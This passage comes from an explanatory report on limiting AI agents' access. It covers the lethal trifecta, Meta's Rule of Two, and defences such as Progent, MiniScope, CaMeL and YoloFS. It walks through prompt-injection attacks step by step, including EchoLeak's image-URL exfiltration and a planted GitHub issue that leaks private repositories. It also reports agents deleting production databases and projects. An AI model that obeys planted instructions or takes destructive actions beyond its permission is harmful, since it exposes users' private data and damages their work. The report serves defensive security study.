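GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%). But it completed a larger share with tool checks (57 of 120, or 48%) and with data tracking (18 of 27, or 67%). The other four models all did better with confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 tasks (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) without a defence. A defence is unlikely to make an agent that much better at its job. More plausibly, the researchers tested the defences on different replications, some with easier tasks. The figures therefore don't show how much work a company would lose by using any of these defences.

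### Real products and failed replications

The researchers ran the models in these experiments in a simple harness they had written, but deployers use finished products. To check whether this difference affected the results, Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive replications in both OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.6-sol, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They switched off approval prompts in both. Both products lost the iCloud files in all three sessions. Neither caused any harm in the other nine replications, and in the Replit rebuild both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

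The researchers' own harness gave almost the same results for these two models, with 3 harmful sessions out of 30 for GPT-5.6-sol and 4 out of 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is reassuring about the destructive replications, but it is a weak test of whether harnesses matter, because nine of the ten replications caused almost no harm in either setting and left a safer harness little to improve. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used many more scenarios to compare four coding products, each with the same five models, and found that the product explained more of the variation in unauthorised actions than the model did. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that on some benchmarks a different harness can change which model appears to perform best.

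As a separate check, a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new builds and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But the two sets agreed on whether a particular incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, which is about what chance would produce. The averages across many replications are therefore much more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

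Twelve replications never reproduced the harm. In three, the harm would have required agents under evaluation to take a step their task didn't call for, such as reaching a machine outside the test. Two were prompt injections, including the crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models the researchers brought in for these retests, recognised both as attacks and refused.

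The other seven were destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the DataTalks.Club and Kiro deletions. Reports of such incidents usually include the harmful command but little of the conversation before it, so the researchers had to guess what had led the agent to run it. Their failure to reproduce the incidents doesn't show that the reports are wrong. In Grigorev's account, for instance, the agent proposed the destroy command only after struggling to remove the duplicates one by one, and a reconstruction that leaves out this struggle may also leave out the reason for the mistake.

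## Which connections are dangerous in combination?

Attackers can steal data much more easily from an agent that can read text from strangers, access private data and send information out. These abilities often come from separate connections that each look reasonable when reviewed alone. In an example from *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a user connects an assistant to a bank account and to a malicious weather service that appears to provide only forecasts. The weather service has no access to the bank, but the text it returns can include instructions for the assistant to look up the user's banking data and pass it on.

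Monitoring individual actions has the same weakness. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, notes that each step in such a theft looks legitimate, for example reading a file and then sending an email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore advises companies to review each capability both alone and in combination. Without guidance on what to look for, this is a lot of work, because ten connections form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

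### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the best-known guidance on this question, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control. External communication includes loading an image or showing the user a link, because a web address can contain stolen data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the external communication. A company that assembles its own agent from several MCP servers has no vendor to make such fixes.

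Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and at a minimum needs human approval or another reliable check.

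The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly because C includes changing things. It therefore covers an attack in which a planted email makes an agent delete the user's mailbox, which the trifecta does not cover because no data leaves. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta also allows all three properties under supervision, whereas Willison tells people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

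Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a session keeps every property it has ever had and passes them on to any sub-agents. This makes sense for untrusted text and private data, which stay in the model's context after the agent loses access to the source. It is less necessary for communication, because the agent can no longer communicate once the harness removes that ability.

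Both rules assume that nobody can reliably block prompt injection. Willison cites an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who attacked 12 published defences and kept adjusting their attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had stopped nearly every attack in their original published tests. Models have improved since then, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection in the replications by Wang and colleagues. But those replications recreated attacks already reported, which is an easier test than facing an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

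### A mail assistant that gains two connections

Suppose a purchasing manager has an assistant that summarises incoming mail. The company later connects it to the document store, which holds supplier contracts, and then lets it send mail.

| What the assistant can do | Text from strangers | Private data | Way out | Can an outsider steal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Mailbox | None | No |
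| Read mail and documents | Yes | Mailbox and contracts | None | No |
| Read mail and documents, and send mail | Yes | Mailbox and contracts | Any email address | Yes |

Once the assistant can send messages, an outsider can use it to steal information. For example, they can email the manager with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward a contract.

The document store adds no new kind of ability, although it probably looks like the most sensitive request. The mailbox already contains private data, and anyone can write to it. Connecting the documents increases what a thief could take, and disconnecting them later would not prevent theft from the mailbox. In Willison's example, a planted email contains a request for the assistant to forward the user's password resets.

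Meta suggests several ways to make such an assistant safer. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but a purchasing manager needs to hear from new suppliers. A better option here is to let it write freely to trusted recipients and have the manager approve everything else. The harness, not the model's instructions, would have to enforce the list of recipients.

The "No" entries in the table are correct only if the assistant has no way to send data out, which is hard to confirm.

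### EchoLeak and the GitHub server

Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email by itself, but researchers at Aim Labs found another way to get data out of it. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot searched the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history for material relevant to each question. An outsider could send the user an email containing instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal material and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

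*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

A customer who checked Copilot's permissions would have found no permission to send anything. Ravia adds that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Customers could have avoided it by not using Copilot with sensitive data, but only Microsoft could block the route by which the data left.

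In the GitHub case, a single connection supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration using GitHub's official MCP server and Claude 4 Opus.

1. An attacker posts an issue, normally a bug report, in the user's public repository and includes instructions for the agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted issue and opens the user's private repositories.
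4. It copies private information into a proposed code change in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The information included the demonstration user's salary and plans to move to South America. Every tool worked as intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem just by changing its server. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose to always allow tool calls.

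The user's credential also gave the agent much more access than the task required. Parkinson and colleagues note that a common type of GitHub token lets an agent use roughly 40 tools on all of the user's repositories, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising the issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the theft, but the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write access.

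Invariant Labs instead proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce this. An agent limited to the public repository could still read strangers' text and publish changes, but it would have no private repository to copy from. The limit would hinder work that spans several repositories. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks an important kind of leak, but a scanner that looks for credentials would probably not detect a salary.

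These are demonstrations, but the tools they rely on are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of MCP servers exposed at least one tool that an attacker could use in such a chain, and that nearly all categories of server contained all three abilities the chain requires.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also leak data without reading any text from a stranger. Suppose a company gives its HR assistant an account that can read every salary, and lets all employees ask it questions. An employee who cannot open the payroll file asks what a colleague earns, and the assistant looks it up. The agent is a confused deputy, because it uses its own access to answer someone who lacks that access. A check for the trifecta would not flag this agent if it reads only company records and replies only to staff.

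As with the online shop's agent, the usual solution is to give the agent only the permissions of the person asking. OpenAI advises companies to verify who an agent is acting for.

That check would not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot was working for a user who was entitled to see all the data, but the instructions came from an outsider's email. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. They argue that a system should take into account both who delegated authority to the agent and where the text behind a proposed action came from. Tracing an action back to a particular piece of text is much harder than looking up a user's permissions, which is routine.

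### How permissions add up across agents

A team of agents can break the Rule of Two even if each agent follows it. For example, a company might have one agent read suppliers' emails, another look up bank details, and a third make payments. If the agents pass text to each other, an instruction planted in an email can reach the agent that pays. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives an example of a team that breaks the rule this way. The paper's check maps the paths between the agents and traces how far untrusted text and private data can travel.

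*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies the same idea to approvals as well as data. Its central concept is effective autonomy, which is everything an agent may do plus everything that the agents it can influence may do.

1. The company arranges its systems in a tree, with divisions at the top, then departments, teams and individual resources.
2. It identifies which agents "meet". Two agents meet if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly.
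3. It calculates a distance between actions on different resources: *distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*. D is the depth of the smallest part of the tree that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for their sensitivity.
4. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if they meet and the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold. For agents that share a resource, these are the actions the influencing agent can write and the other can read.
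5. It follows the arrows to find each agent's effective autonomy.

For example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a division at depth 1. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two resources in different teams within Finance are only about 0.05 apart.

A system satisfies "least autonomy" if no agent's effective autonomy extends too far, the company has explicitly allowed every connection, and no agents can collude. Collusion here means a dangerous arrangement of permissions, whether or not the agents plan anything. An agent might be able to influence the agent that approves its requests, or approve access for an agent it can influence. Influence could also connect areas the company wants to keep separate.

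Parisel tried the method on one invented company with ten agents, 18 resources and no direct communication between agents. One agent requests a release and writes the evidence that another reads before deciding whether to approve the release. Neither agent exceeds its individual limit, so checking each agent's span separately would miss the problem.

The example's findings also depend heavily on the threshold, which Parisel sets at exactly the distance between Finance and Engineering. Both pairs of agents found to be colluding have that same score, so a slightly higher threshold would remove both findings. If the requesting and approving agents were both entirely in Finance, their score would be too low for an arrow, even though an agent that can influence approval of its own payments is dangerous in any department.

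The static analysis examines configured permissions, not what agents do. It ignores timing and conditional approvals, so it can miss real risks or flag paths that no agent could use. It also assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it. Parisel acknowledges these limits and presents the results as reasons for a review, not proof of danger. Nobody yet knows how many false alarms the method would produce in a real company. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit accumulated access among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

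### Objections to the rules

Many useful agents need all three parts of the trifecta. A mail assistant is most useful if it can read new messages, consult old ones and reply. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts agents. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses don't fit the Rule of Two well, such as background work where stopping for approval is impractical.

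One way to reduce the danger is to restrict an ability instead of removing it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, but it needs confirmation before booking anything. It also opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, because an address it wrote itself could carry private data. Approval works only if people read the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests, although many were probably harmless.

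The rules also treat each property as either present or absent, although its extent matters a great deal. The online shop's support agent has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. But if it uses only the logged-in customer's permissions, an attacker who writes to it can access only their own orders. Requiring approval for every refund just because the agent has all three properties would be excessive.

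Some automated checks are stricter still. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a company policy that never lets an agent both read the database and send external email, whether or not it reads untrusted text. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) also leaves untrusted content out of its test for the trifecta, because exposure to it depends on how an agent is used, not on what its tools can do. This strictness is sensible, since most agents eventually read something a stranger wrote. But banning database access together with external email would also stop an agent from emailing customers their own invoices.

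A more serious objection is that the rules do little about mistakes, although at least two-fifths of the harmful cases in every incident catalogue involved no attacker. Replit's agent could access and change a production database, but no text from a stranger contributed to the deletion. An agent with that access can satisfy the Rule of Two. Meta's examples of acceptable designs include a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted data.

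Meta acknowledges this limit, saying that the rule supplements least privilege and does not by itself protect against mistakes or excessive permissions. OpenAI suggests measuring the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This measure covers both mistakes and attacks. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but the payment would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

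## How is an agent's access narrowed, and what does that cost?

A deployer can narrow an agent's access at every step from the list of tools it receives to the action a tool carries out. In practice, companies mostly rely on shorter tool lists, separate accounts, expiring credentials and human approval. Researchers have built tighter controls that adjust to each task and block most attacks in tests, but these exist mainly in papers. Every method blocks some work, causes delays, adds administration or interrupts users, and some users respond by switching the protection off.

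### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. The £30 refund for the broken kettle in order 4417, handled by the online shop's support agent, illustrates how they differ.

1. Tool list: the shop gives the agent an order lookup and a refund function, and leaves out the function that changes the shop's bank account.
2. Call: no step needs the refund function until the lookup has found the order, so the harness can withhold it until then.
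3. Arguments: the harness accepts a refund only for order 4417, only up to £30 and only to the card that paid.
4. Returned data: the lookup returns the item, the price and the delivery status, without the customer's address.
5. Delegation: if the agent starts a sub-agent to write the apology, the sub-agent cannot issue refunds.

Many systems apply at most the first level. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all of its tools whether or not the task needs them, and providers advise users to enable tools manually as needed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they could limit the tool list but did not, by default, check whether a particular call was authorised. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers, 9 of the 35 participants had put access controls on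 their agents' data and tools.

A tool list that lets an agent refund £30 for the kettle also lets it refund £300 for somebody else's television. Ordinary access tokens have the same weakness. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, grants permission for transfers in general, even when the user's task calls for only a transfer of $100 to Bob.

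The arguments an agent passes to a tool can also disclose too much. The company that runs the tool has its own data policies, so *ToolMinimize* (2026) checks each call before the agent sends it and rewrites it to expose less private data. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent has read any project files or tool output. Sub-agents take their authority from that limit, so text planted in a file cannot raise it.

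The lower levels are more precise, but somebody has to specify what the task needs. This is fairly easy for refunds, which are all similar, but much harder when a user asks an assistant to sort out next week's meetings.

### Identities, tokens and production credentials

Giving each agent its own account is an established practice. The shop can then restrict or close the support agent's account without affecting staff, and its logs show which actions the agent took. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based permissions may read or change sensitive data it was not meant to reach.

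An account's credential can be permanent or temporary. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire automatically and just-in-time access, which grants a higher permission only when an action requires it. The shop's agent could start with a credential that proves only which program it is. When the agent proposes the kettle refund, a separate service would check the order and issue a token that expires a few minutes later. Surapani and colleagues warn that the first credential must not carry broad authority, because attackers would then have reason to steal it instead of the temporary token.

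Some of this is available today. GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. Amazon's cloud can restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's can attach a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft's can limit an agent's account by role. But according to Surapani and colleagues, none of these services records which user's task justifies a call. The shop's token would show that the agent may issue refunds, but not that this customer asked for one.

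Expiry limits how long a thief can use a token, but it doesn't protect against mistakes the agent makes while the token is valid. Tokens also expire at a set time, so one may outlast its task or expire before the task is finished. Goel adds that a deployer needs extra infrastructure to manage the tokens, and that narrow scopes can complicate an agent's work.

Separate production credentials apply the same idea to a whole environment. The agent gets credentials for the test system, and only a person or a fixed release process has the credentials for the live one. This would have prevented the deletions at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club. But somebody then has to move finished work into production, and the agent may struggle with faults that appear only with real data. A copy of the live data with the personal details removed helps, but the deployer has to keep it up to date.

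### Human approval and approval fatigue

When deployers cannot decide in advance whether to allow an action, they often have the agent ask a person. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how products did this in December 2025. Claude asked for permission for every call to a custom MCP server, while Codex asked only for riskier operations, such as using the network. The ready-made connectors in ChatGPT and Claude asked once, when the user first connected a service.

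Asking the user for permission only once is convenient, but it gives them a single chance to notice an excessive request. Six of the nine connectors that Zhu and colleagues list requested more permissions than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised as only reading emails, but the permissions it requested also let it change and delete them.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions often leads to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues found that users turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The prompts can also be hard to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a short script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The option to stop asking covered every future edit to any file made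 with the same command. Even a careful user cannot tell what a setup script contains from a request to run it.

Surapani and colleagues suggest that approval prompts show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, and let the person narrow or edit the request as well as approve or refuse it. They would reserve these prompts for decisions that matter, which is also the purpose of the shop's £50 refund threshold.

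A pilot programme in Utah limits what a medical AI can prescribe and relaxes physician review in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*) that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

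The list limits the damage from the first day, because the AI cannot prescribe a dangerous pill whatever the model produces. The stages concentrate the doctors' time on the period when they know least about the system. They are also more informative than Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a small test inbox, because the patients are real from the start. But 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal uncommon errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, doctors would have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 100 patients, and a less than 1% chance of seeing none in the first 500. After the 100th patient, doctors can also catch a bad prescription only after the AI has issued it.

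### Why fixed policies fit changing tasks badly

Utah's list suits its purpose because acne treatment differs little from one patient to the next. A coding agent, however, may need to read a single file for one task and reorganise a whole project for the next. A fixed policy written for the first task would block the second, so a policy that allows both has to give the agent more access than the first needs.

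Zhong and colleagues found that both loose and tight policies led to harm. Some harnesses let the agent change anything in the project folder, and agents overwrote credential files and discarded unsaved work. Tight policies did harm indirectly, because users turned protections off. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, the harness then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to disable the sandbox altogether.

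The Model Context Protocol recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). This avoids granting broad access at the outset, but someone still has to judge each request. Several research systems try to make those judgements easier or less frequent.

### Rules that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email.

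1. From the request alone, the model writes a rule that allows one action, a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes new rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. These widen the agent's access, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts the posting rule to that recipient. This narrows access, so it takes effect automatically.
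4. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

A solver, a program that compares the logic of the old and new rules, determines whether a change widens access. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore cannot widen access without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers automatically approved every rule change that widened an agent's access, so this result did not depend on careful human review. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Approval was needed for 6% of the rule changes, which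 is a small burden if that figure also holds for real work.

The agent in the main test ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, which has also been superseded, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any defence and 0.5% with Progent, so newer models leave fewer attacks for such a system to prevent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks tool calls but not the text that the agent returns, so a planted instruction could still make the agent give the user a false answer.

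Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope uses the permission scopes that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it. The user can grant these once, for the session, or permanently, as on a phone. MiniScope checks every call and holds the credentials itself, so the agent can't use them elsewhere. If an email contains a planted instruction telling the agent to delete the email after replying, the user sees a request for permission to delete mail and can refuse.

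Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope added a delay of 1% to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Having to confirm 60% of requests would probably cause the fatigue that MiniScope is meant to reduce. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops, and it cannot stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as one that sends an email to the wrong person.

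There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. If two different sets would both work, the choice depends on how the solver scores them. MiniScope's solver counts the operations each scope allows, so an extra permission to delete an email adds no more to the score than an extra permission to read one.

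*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) works mainly on the first two levels, the tool list and the individual call. It first inventories the agent's tools by analysing the agent's code and running each tool, and labels any tool that makes lasting changes as high-risk. While the agent is only reading, it can use all the low-risk tools. When it proposes a high-risk call, AgenTRIM exposes only the tool being called, and a second language model checks the call against a summary of the task so far. In one test, an agent encountered a planted instruction to send money to an attacker, and AgenTRIM withheld the payment tool.

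The inventory missed 0.3% of the tools across 500 test agents. Betser and colleagues also report much lower attack success on AgentDojo with little loss of completed work, but tasks took about 1.85 times as long. The checking model may be a weak point, because its summary draws on tool outputs, which may include an attacker's text.

### Where the check runs

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where a check runs. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may bypass it by reaching a tool another way. A check at the service is harder to avoid, but often has no information beyond the credential.

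*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the permission check in a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Each message from a user carries a cryptographic signature, and the gateway applies that user's permissions to whatever the agent then tries to do. Across eight attack scenarios, most of the 15 models tested without the gateway refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kodathala drew the scenarios from the same collection of incidents that informed the design of the controls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

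Kodathala also found that a gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. When two agent products kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A deployer has to switch off every overlapping tool, which may remove functions that users want.

Rules about individual calls also need tools whose calls have a clear meaning. A rule can limit the amount in a refund call, but it can do little about a call to click at a point on the screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that these designs do not suit agents that operate browsers, phones or whole computers. General-purpose tools such as browser control make up half of MCP downloads by Stein's count, so the most detailed limits are least suited to some of the most widely installed tools.

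### Tracking where data came from

Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence, such as the purchasing manager's assistant reading a contract and then emailing it to a stranger.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and elsewhere, deals with this by tracking data through the whole task. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an invoice number, but cannot call any tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, labelling each value with its source and checking those labels before passing the value to a tool. These checks would prevent a contract from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's email, even if the email completely controlled the output of the model that read it.

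When Wang and colleagues applied this kind of tracking to their replications, it prevented all of the original harm and most of the adapted variants. However, it slows agents down. Betser and colleagues put the running time of CaMeL and a similar system, AgentArmor, at roughly three to nine times normal. They took those figures from the systems' own papers, so the comparison with AgenTRIM is rough. CaMeL is also less flexible because it writes its plan before reading any untrusted text. This suits a request to pay a particular invoice, but not a request to do whatever tasks are on an emailed to-do list.

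Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* calls designs like CaMeL promising but says no mainstream harness has adopted them. Sophos, which sells security products, recommends simpler measures that companies can take within six months.

### Staging and undo

Another approach lets the agent act but keeps the results provisional. Programmers already do this with version control, which stores earlier copies of their code, but version control covers only selected files, and the agent can delete the history. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, covers every file the agent can reach.

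1. The agent runs a command without asking. YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the real files as they were.
2. If the command tries to read something sensitive, such as a login key in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user, because nobody can undo a disclosure.
3. After the command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed, and can return to the state before it.
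4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the effects looked like part of the task. One script, for example, copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to reject, but the researchers did not test whether real users would notice them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is easier to miss in a list of several hundred changes, as a larger project might produce.

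Staging also reduced interruptions. The researchers gave several coding products 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Product | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS on both measures by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user only when a command had to leave it. In the tasks with hidden effects, though, Codex's request showed the command but not its effect on the files. The interruption count also leaves out the final review that YoloFS requires, because it covers only the points where the agent has to wait for the user.

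YoloFS slowed reading and writing by no more than about 2% in single-file tests, so speed is hardly an obstacle. Its main limitation is that it covers only files. Other systems can partly imitate it by delaying actions. For example, the shop could hold the day's refunds until the evening so that staff can cancel a suspicious batch before the money leaves, but every refund would then take longer.

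### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed giving agents a limited budget for extra access, an arrangement they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner has set, and can return them early. A separate ceiling forbids certain combinations outright, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The charge for borrowed access is:

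*cost per minute = multiplier × power of the borrowed permissions*

Read permission has a power of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests add a surcharge. The agent sees these prices when it plans, and a separate program enforces them.

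Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coding agent that has to repair a public project. The agent has already read comments from strangers, so the session has one of the three properties, and reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds a second property, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions, which costs 93 units in total, including the surcharge. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

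In a second simulated task, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private project after another in order to publish them. The budget covers only eight, and the owner receives one request for 22 projects instead of 22 separate prompts. It would be hard to approve such a large request by accident when the agent is supposed to be summarising comments. But the ceiling is what prevents the theft. It stops any session that has combined strangers' text with private code from publishing anything, and a fixed rule with no prices would have done the same.

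The budget limits how long an agent holds access, but copying a file takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring separate approval for irreversible actions. An attacker could also halt legitimate work by using up the budget. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need an exception. The guarantees fail if the agent has another credential that the system has no record of, such as one left in its environment.

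The simulation shows how the prices would work, but not whether a real model would respond to them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of that question with eight models and 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three of which had far more power than the job required. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

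Labelling each tool with its power and a cost out of ten made the models less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response times had no such effect. Most models still used a powerful tool after each ordinary one had failed once. The power and cost labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best case, the combination raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

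In the other half of those scenarios, the model still chose a powerful tool or left the work unfinished. If the shop knows that a job never needs the database tool, removing it from the list takes less work and is more reliable than labelling it. Labels are more useful for tools that an agent needs occasionally. The experiment enforced nothing, so it doesn't show whether a budget that can run out would change the models' choices more.

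## Who decides what an agent may reach, and who answers for it?

Somebody has to set each limit on an agent's access, such as a tool list or a budget for extra permissions. That may be a software vendor, an administrator, a developer or an employee who clicks "allow". The person or company that sets the limit usually gains from the access, but someone else often bears the loss if the agent does damage. Governments advise companies to make somebody responsible for their agents, but mostly let companies choose who. Little of this advice is binding yet.

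### Four routes to a connection

Companies can acquire agents without a formal purchase. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* lists plugins, workflows that employees build without code, new features in existing software, and quick internal scripts as other routes. At the online shop, each of the four connections might come about differently.

The vendor of the shop's accounting software adds an AI assistant and switches it on for every customer. Nobody at the shop has made an integration decision, yet the assistant can read the shop's accounts. An administrator may be able to turn it off, if they hear about it. Replit's shared database was also a vendor's default, and Lemkin did not know about it.

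An administrator approves the support agent's connection. The IT manager reviews the request, creates an account for the agent and records what it may do. The manager can refuse the request, but the review may not be thorough. AIwire (2025), reporting on a survey by the identity-software company SailPoint, wrote that people usually go through an approval process involving their managers, whereas agents often get access directly from IT, faster and with fewer checks.

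A developer creates another connection by installing an MCP server on a laptop so that a coding agent can query the order database. The developer gives the server a database key they already have, so the database logs the agent's queries under the developer's name. Uninstalling the server does not cancel the key.

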